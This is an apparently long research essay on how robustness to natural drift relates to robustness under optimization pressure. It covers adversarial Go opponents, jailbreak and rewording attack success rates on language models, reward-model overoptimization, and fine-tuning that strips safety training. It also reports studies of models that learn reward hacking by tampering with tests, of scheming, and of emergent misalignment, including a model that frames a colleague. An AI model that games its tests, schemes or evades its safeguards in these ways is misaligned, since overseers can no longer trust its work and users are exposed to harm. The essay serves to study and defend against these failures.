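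ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Classifiers with a high ρ under attack didn't tend to have a high ρ on ImageNetV2; the correlation was −0.05. The correlation between ρ under noise, blur and similar corruptions and ρ on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so the link that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and nearby errors doesn't seem to extend to new photographs. Both correlations are low partly because there was little robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict, since even the best of the accurate classifiers beat the curve by only about two points. But if training on attacks helped much with new photographs, the classifiers trained that way would have stood out.

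The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images. In the best case, a classifier trained with 300 million extra images cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Size alone doesn't explain this, since another classifier trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted. When Taori and colleagues trained classifiers on parts of ImageNet, with fewer images or fewer categories, effective robustness stayed the same.

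Attack training helped on some natural tests. One of them scores a classifier on its worst answer among neighboring video frames. Attack-trained classifiers beat the prediction on that test by an average of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on the first set, they still scored an average of 8.5 points below comparable classifiers without attack training. The test also resembles an attack, because neighboring frames differ only slightly and only the worst answer counts.

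That explanation doesn't work for ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One attack-trained classifier beat its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R by 22.7 points, and beat its counterpart without attack training by 5.7 points. So attack training can help with real drift, but not reliably. A parallel study of 40 classifiers by Djolonga and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions to Taori and colleagues.

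ImageNet-A has features of both kinds of test. Its makers collected ordinary photographs and kept only those that a network called ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues group it with the natural tests because nobody altered the pictures, but selecting pictures by failure is optimization pressure on ResNet-50. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance. Among more accurate ones, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The pressure weakened quickly for later systems, as it can with a fixed library of old attacks.

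### From strong play to trained opponents

The board game Go offers an unusually clear test of the reverse inference, that success in ordinary conditions implies robustness under search. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and lookahead, measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. Human opponents nearly always try to win by playing well, not by studying KataGo's particular errors, so its record of beating them is mostly evidence of robustness to natural drift.

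In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first opponent exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends games. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no lookahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo repaired with a simple rule about ending games.

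Wang and colleagues then trained another opponent against the repaired program. At 4,096 visits, the new opponent won 95.7% of games against that program and 97.3% against the original. It still won 72% of 50 games when the original used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

This opponent plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

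KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the flaw, that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network has too few examples to learn from. According to an estimate in a comment on another online post, *Go has been un-solved*, rings used to occur in much less than a few tenths of a percent of those games. An opponent that gets a ring in most of its games makes such positions hundreds of times more common, which is an example of the density-ratio argument.

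To remedy this, KataGo's developers began training it on rings in December 2022, with 0.08% of its practice games starting from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried two other defenses. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

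| Defended program | Wins by an earlier opponent | Wins by a further-trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | under 5% (256 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

New opponents kept beating KataGo as its developers added more training positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, one won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. Another won 91% of games against the same network at 512 visits by exploiting a flaw unrelated to rings. A third won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

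The defenses did make attacks harder. A separately trained opponent using less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks on KataGo infeasible. That would take a lot of computation, because finding new attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training against them. Rings also have a vast number of variants. KataGo's developer notes that each opponent tends to find one or two that work and stop there, so each round of defense covers only a small part of the failure set.

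*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a more promising design that mixes the two types of network. It lost 23.9% of games to the original ring opponent, compared with 70.4% for a conventional network. But every game started from one of 24 known openings, and the study did not train a new opponent against the design. The result therefore doesn't show that the design would withstand a new opponent, since the plain vision transformer had also looked safe against the original one.

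The May 2024 network appears to be the latest one that anyone has published a newly trained opponent against. KataGo's training site added a stronger large network in April 2026, but its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they can't be used to tell whether the flaw remains.

The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96%, but a retrained attacker then found a new weak point.

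### Two sources of error in language models

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, put both problems into one formula. The quantity that a developer would like to minimize is

R_pop = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼q [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a prompt, y is a harmful answer, and q is the distribution of such pairs in natural language. The loss L is high when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and δ is any change to the prompt from an allowed set Δ. The average is taken over natural variation in prompts, and the maximum is taken over the allowed changes to each prompt.

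Developers can't compute either part exactly. They replace q with a finite collection of prompts, which causes error if the collection is unrepresentative. They also replace the maximum with the worst change that a limited search finds, which causes error if the search misses a worse one. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models has concentrated on the search and neglected the data. In their view, this is why a model may refuse an elaborate optimized attack and then comply with the plain request reworded in the past tense.

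Their method, *Distributional Adversarial Training*, addresses both errors. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere and so can generate prompts that would plausibly lead to a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then trained it to refuse these prompts while a search altered the numbers that represent the words. A KL penalty kept its behavior on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

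Hu and colleagues also prove that |R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε, where R_diff is the same risk computed with generated prompts and M is the largest size the loss can have. The term ε is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most a tenth of the loss's possible range. But they assume a value of ε rather than measuring it. The bound also applies to all generated prompts, whereas the training used only the most effective 16 in 1,000.

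The experiments are stronger evidence. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, as the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked.

| Additional training | Gradient-guided search | 1,000 random alterations | Natural-looking prompts | Any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Against search only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
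| On generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training against search left the model vulnerable to natural-looking prompts, and training on generated prompts left it vulnerable to search. Combining the two did much better than the best earlier method, against which attacks succeeded 77% of the time overall. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, attacks succeeded 18% of the time against the combination and 75% against the earlier method. The combination made Llama less willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, with its score falling from 66% to 46%. Training against search alone caused the same drop, so a greater tendency to refuse doesn't explain why the combination did better.

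The column for natural-looking prompts is an imperfect measure of robustness to natural drift. Those prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, which favors the models trained on that kind of prompt. Hu and colleagues did not test the translations and past-tense requests that motivated their work. The column also doesn't measure drift alone, because the generator is meant to elicit harmful answers and only one of many prompts has to succeed.

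Training on more prompts per behavior did help: as the number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural-looking prompts fell from 54% to 22% (the main results give 32% for 16). But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts, the rate was 61%. As with the image classifiers, the content of the training data mattered more than the amount.

### When one result is evidence for the other

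Robustness to search is evidence about drift insofar as the drift stays inside the region that the search covered. If a guarantee rules out failures in a set of cases A, then

Q(F) ≤ 1 − Q(A),

so the new failure rate can't exceed the share of new cases outside A. For neighboring video frames that share may be small. For new photographs it is close to 100%, and the guarantee implies almost nothing. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a guarantee, since new opponents beat each defended version of KataGo.

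Robustness to drift is evidence about robustness to optimization pressure if the optimizer has few tries and learns nothing from them. Against a more strategic optimizer, even a comparison between defenses may not hold. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) found clear differences between defenses with ordinary simulated users, but these largely disappeared after a few strategic attempts.

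Failures carry over from one setting to the other more reliably than successes do. If ordinary users stumble on a failure, a searcher who can send the same inputs can reach it too. But a failure found by search proves only that a failing input exists, not that drift will often reach it. KataGo, for example, lost to a program that amateurs could beat, yet it remained far stronger than any ordinary human opponent.

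Researchers can also look for a correlation between the two kinds of robustness across many systems, but it may not hold once developers train for one of them. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred pictures predicted accuracy on new photographs better than accuracy on most other synthetic tests did. Yet classifiers trained on such pictures gained little effective robustness on the new photographs.

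## Does safety training hold up under new settings and further optimization?

Language models usually change after safety training. Developers compress them to run on cheaper hardware and train them further on programming and other tasks, and customers fine-tune them on their own data. Some of these changes have nothing to do with safety, while others reward behavior that the developers had trained out. Much safety training also itself optimizes for a high score on a reward model.

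### Optimizing a learned score

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually check the reward model on *held-out* comparisons, which were not in its training data. If it predicts 75% of them correctly, it will probably do about as well on similar answers later, so held-out accuracy is evidence of robustness to drift. But training a language model to maximize the score is a search for high-scoring answers, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Such answers can be too rare to affect held-out accuracy.

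Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they call *overoptimization*.

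Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R(d) the gain in gold score. Two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For example, if the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, the best n is about 150, and the answers return to their starting quality when n is about 24 million.

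The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reaches such distances much more easily than best-of-n because, without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers also found weak evidence for their hypothesis that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand equal amounts of optimization. If the hypothesis is right, held-out tests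 can rank reward models, but they don't show how far one can safely optimize any of them.

The simplest explanation, regressional Goodhart, cannot by itself account for the fall in the gold score. With independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. To counter this, developers can collect fresh judgments of the new answers and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add together, dividing the optimization into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k.

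The experiment leaves out two problems. People may approve of an answer that doesn't give them what they want, and a model that is capable enough might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models in the experiment were too weak to do.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

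### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often penalize KL divergence during training, hoping to stop before the peak. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty worked much like ending training early. The gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions the penalty doesn't protect at all. The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A bell curve is *light-tailed* because its extreme values become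 rare much faster.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Then one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If training raises that frequency to one in a thousand, these errors add at least one point to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. Errors above a million could add the same point at a KL divergence below 0.00003. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by one point would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

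With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so their true value doesn't improve. This is an extreme example of why low KL divergence is a poor guarantee of safety.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value increases without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

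To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Using its best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 but hardly raise the average score. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, since the search covered a tiny share of the possible strings.

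But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score in the OpenAI experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other answers exactly. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large positive error, so selecting harder for the score keeps returning mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

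A different penalty can handle some heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare outputs much likelier. It proves that for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward bounded. The answers could still get worse within that bound.

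A KL limit that is safe for one model or method may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with an objective that doesn't keep them close to the starting model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the smaller and larger models did not immediately collapse at similar KL divergences. Training with a KL constraint remained stable.

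### How much optimization the data can support

The safe amount of optimization should also depend on how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

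σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both terms come from the fact that the best of n independent draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A KL budget of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify a good answer outside that set. The smaller term limits the gain, so a developer who raises K far beyond ln M can expect no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

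Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached closely followed √ln M, which grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted equally well.

The formula describes the highest achievable gain but doesn't describe the decline after the peak. The experiments also located each peak using the gold model, which a developer working with human preferences doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

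### Trained behavior in new settings

Even with a perfect reward model, developers would need to know whether good behavior in training carries over to other settings. One important case is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied training models not to scheme. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites the study as evidence that the effects of this training weaken only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities. That is evidence of robustness to drift, provided the capability training did not reward scheming. Training on a task that rewarded concealment would be a different and harder test.

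Other results that Khursheed and colleagues review are mixed. In one study, the effects of training on documents about a model's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In other studies, capabilities training partly removed the effects of alignment training, or a small fraction of conflicting examples erased them.

Good behavior in one setting can also hide bad behavior in another. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Mixing in harmless data can stop this behavior on standard tests without removing it elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers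 to a standard set of questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in training produced a larger gap. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the rate with the code-like format was 0.41%, but this was still about ten times the rate without it.

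These failures can appear under natural drift, since ordinary users mention fishing trips and programmers ask for answers in code. Dubiński and colleagues found the failures because they knew what the bad training data looked like. A developer who doesn't know which bad examples got into the data could run the standard questions, see almost no failures, and have no reason to test prompts that mention fish.

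### Rounding and random noise

Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. The rounding introduces small errors, but nobody chooses them for their effect on refusals. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of rounding and of random noise on Llama 3 8B. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, according to each of two automated judges. General ability is average accuracy on 11 unrelated tasks.

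| Change | HarmBench judge | Llama Guard judge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 18.3% | 65.3% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Strongest noise in weights | 16.7% | 22.3% | 59.9% |
| Strongest noise in activations | 23.3% | 62.7% | 51.8% |

Rounding only the weights roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers and lowered general ability by 2.5 points. A company that tested the unrounded model but released the rounded one would have underestimated its rate of harmful answers by about half. The results under the strongest noise are harder to interpret because the judges disagree widely and the model had also become much worse at everything else.

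Liu and colleagues define the *perturbation robustness gap* as

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where θ is the model's weights, f is its loss on safety examples, v is random Gaussian noise and ρ sets the size of the change. Because the formula averages over random directions, it measures robustness to natural drift. A measure of robustness to optimization pressure would use the worst direction of a given size instead.

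Liu and colleagues reduced the gap with a short extra stage of training that tries small random changes to the weights and favors weights that keep the model safe under them. For the model with both weights and activations rounded, ordinary additional safety training had cut the rate of harmful answers from 25.7% to 14.7%, as scored by the HarmBench judge. The extra stage lowered the rate to 12.3% and added about 13% to the training time. The earlier geometric argument implies that training against random noise may also push the nearest failure somewhat farther away, but Liu and colleagues did not search for the worst direction.

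### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety training far more than noise does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the models' attack success rate on those requests rose to as much as 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

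Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual training examples that push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three sets did comparable damage, so refusals can fail even when nobody has chosen the data carefully or knows there is a risk.

To explain this, they measured *Fisher information*, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For refusals, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning then made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one component of the last layer, but science answers only 1.2 times as sensitive. Refusing seems to depend on a few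 directions near the model's output, and fine-tuning on almost anything disturbs them. Random noise spreads over billions of directions, most of which probably don't matter for refusals.

The fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests. Signals associated with refusing still appeared in the middle and late layers, but signals associated with complying had become stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved the attack success rate without any change to the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Guo and colleagues also tried to limit the damage in advance by training only a small set of added weights or by using an optimizer that avoids sensitive regions. Both methods helped, but less as the fine-tuning data grew.

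*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several other explanations that are compatible with this one. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Another is that safe models occupy a "safe basin" in the space of weights, and further training can move a model out of it.

This may not be purely drift. The fine-tuning data contained no refusals, so every example showed a model doing what the user asked. Training on these examples selects to some extent for answering any request, much as the billing assistant learns always to give the customer an answer. Selection plays a larger role in studies that choose the fine-tuning data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a proximity filter to pick harmless recordings, and fine-tuning on them raised attack success on models that process speech from single digits to as much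 as 87%.

Further training doesn't always have this effect. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), a study by Plaut found that safety training persisted in AI agents when developers later optimized them for helpfulness. Plaut's study and the anti-scheming study differ from Guo and colleagues' experiments in their models, behaviors and training methods, so it isn't clear why the results differ. A developer can't assume either outcome and has to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

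### Rewards for cheating

In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its program. A developer who accidentally rewards this puts optimization pressure on the model's honesty about its work. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The tasks did not reward this wider misbehavior, so for that behavior the training was closer to natural drift than to optimization pressure.

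*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) recounts that after ordinary RLHF, a misaligned model behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable so that the model doesn't learn it as disobedience. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can later trigger misaligned behavior. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers under such a prompt and then used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11% to 22% of its answers were misaligned, depending on which model had written the training answers.

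In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, the prompt described ways to cheat and included a request not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most KL penalty settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only two of the four then cheated.

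Rewarding cheating produced cheating fairly reliably, but the wider misbehavior was much less consistent across models. Averaged over six evaluations, the rate of misbehavior was about 4% to 6% for the most misaligned models in the first version and 6% to 13% for the models that learned to cheat in the second. One of these second-version models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one evaluation, but its overall rate was not clearly higher than that of a comparison model trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. When Golechha and colleagues combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned overall.

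Khursheed and colleagues asked whether earlier safety training could prevent a model from learning bad behavior when it is later rewarded. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests in a particular format and penalized harmful answers to all other requests.

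Without the constitution training, the model's rate of harmful answers to new harmful requests in that format rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the rate was 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps it had reached about the same level as in the original model. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm delayed the rise about as much, so the delay did not come from learning that rule.

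The constitution training did change how the models reasoned. When they gave a harmful answer, 92% of the time they first argued that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after training with the same rewards.

In the second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. But the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the training. The first experiment had also made them hardly more likely to lie, whereas it made the original model clearly more likely to. The constitution training therefore lost most of its effect on the behavior that the new rewards targeted, but kept some of its effect on other behavior.

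### Fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. This is the most direct form of optimization pressure, because it trains the model to do what safety training is meant to prevent. The developer can't limit the number of attempts or close an account, so the only limits are the person's data, skill and computing power.

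Deliberately weakening safety training can take few resources. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that even limited fine-tuning on harmful data can substantially weaken it, and that cheaper methods have made fine-tuning accessible to more people. The experiments with milder changes also suggest an upper limit on the resources needed. If 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals, someone who wants to undo them in the same model needs no more than those examples. Likewise, anyone with the weights and enough computation could repeat the short training that made gpt-oss-20b answer harmful requests in one format.

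Some defenses work only if the defender controls the fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* proposes one called SAFEHOLD, which adds a preference for safe answers and refusals to the fine-tuning objective. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could use it, but someone who has the weights can leave that preference out.

Open-weight models need resistance to harmful fine-tuning built into their weights before release. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which reinforcement learning toward beneficial traits made models more resistant than a baseline with the same amount of computation. Such resistance makes safeguards harder to remove, but a test at one search budget can't show that the safeguards would survive a larger one. In Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment, the constitution-trained models looked clearly safer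 than the original model after 60 steps but about the same after 120.

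## How well do refusals hold against rewording and against deliberate search?

The best-defended commercial models refuse almost every harmful request that is stated plainly. Plain requests are the easiest test, because the sender doesn't disguise them or adjust them to the model's answers. Harder tests use known *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, or reword each request to make it more persuasive. The hardest tests are adaptive, meaning that a program, or skilled people with hours to work, revise their attempts based on the model's answers.

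FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, wrote 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts disagreed about how clearly harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. Still, every model tested declined almost all of the requests when no jailbreak was used.

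Chatbots refuse other plain requests less often. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as people planning violence to test ten popular chatbots. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Some of the help, such as a map of a high school campus, would be harmless for most users, so the chatbot had to infer the danger from the rest of the conversation. A high refusal rate on explicit requests is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will refuse even plain requests when the danger depends on context.

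### Fixed attacks, rewording and search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared several levels of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories and were sent to three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The mildest attack applied six fixed alterations to each request. In one-shot rewording, an attacker model rewrote the request persuasively without seeing any answer. In the two adaptive attacks, the attacker model worked on one wording at a time in one and on several at once in the other.

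An automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and a panel of five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alterations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive, one wording at a time (partial test) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
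| Adaptive, several wordings at once | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The success rates for fixed alterations and for search aren't directly comparable, because each of the six alterations of a request counts as an attempt, while a whole search counts as one attempt however many messages it sends. The 80 successful alterations against Opus 4.8 worked on at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the total, and the 17 against Fable 5 worked on at most 0.2%. The search over several wordings therefore succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests as the fixed alterations did for Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5. Comparing the raw percentages would instead give factors of 50 and more than 100.

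Feedback explains only part of the advantage of search over one-shot rewording. Against both Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first of the search's three steps, when the attacker had little or no feedback to use. A search also makes several attempts at each request, so some of its advantage comes from repeated tries, as with best-of-n.

Against Fable 5.1, search did hardly better than a single rewording. If a model answers harmful requests when given a plausible professional reason, that weakness could matter under natural drift too, because people with legitimate reasons for asking about crime or violence also explain themselves persuasively. The model may then give harmful answers without anyone searching for them.

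The models also failed on different topics. Across one-shot rewording and the search over several wordings combined, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 did worst on requests about phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company that chose the model with the lowest overall attack success rate could still get the worst of the three on the topics its users ask about.

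### Refusing more often without being harder to break

Both attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models succeeded least often against Fable 5. Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that received an answer.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that received an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
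| Success among answered attempts, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success among answered attempts, one-shot rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears under deliberate search. Fable 5 had looked more robust mainly because it answered less often. The differences remain under one-shot rewording, so refusing to answer can't explain them.

The overall rate is the better measure of protection, because an empty reply protects a potential victim as well as a refusal does. The rate among answered attempts is more useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if the model were made less evasive. Comparisons between models on that second rate are still rough, because each model answered a different set of messages. If Fable 5 returned empty replies mostly to the crudest attempts, the attempts it answered were harder than average to resist. An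 empty reply might also come from a filter outside the model, in which case excluding those attempts would ignore one of the defenses.

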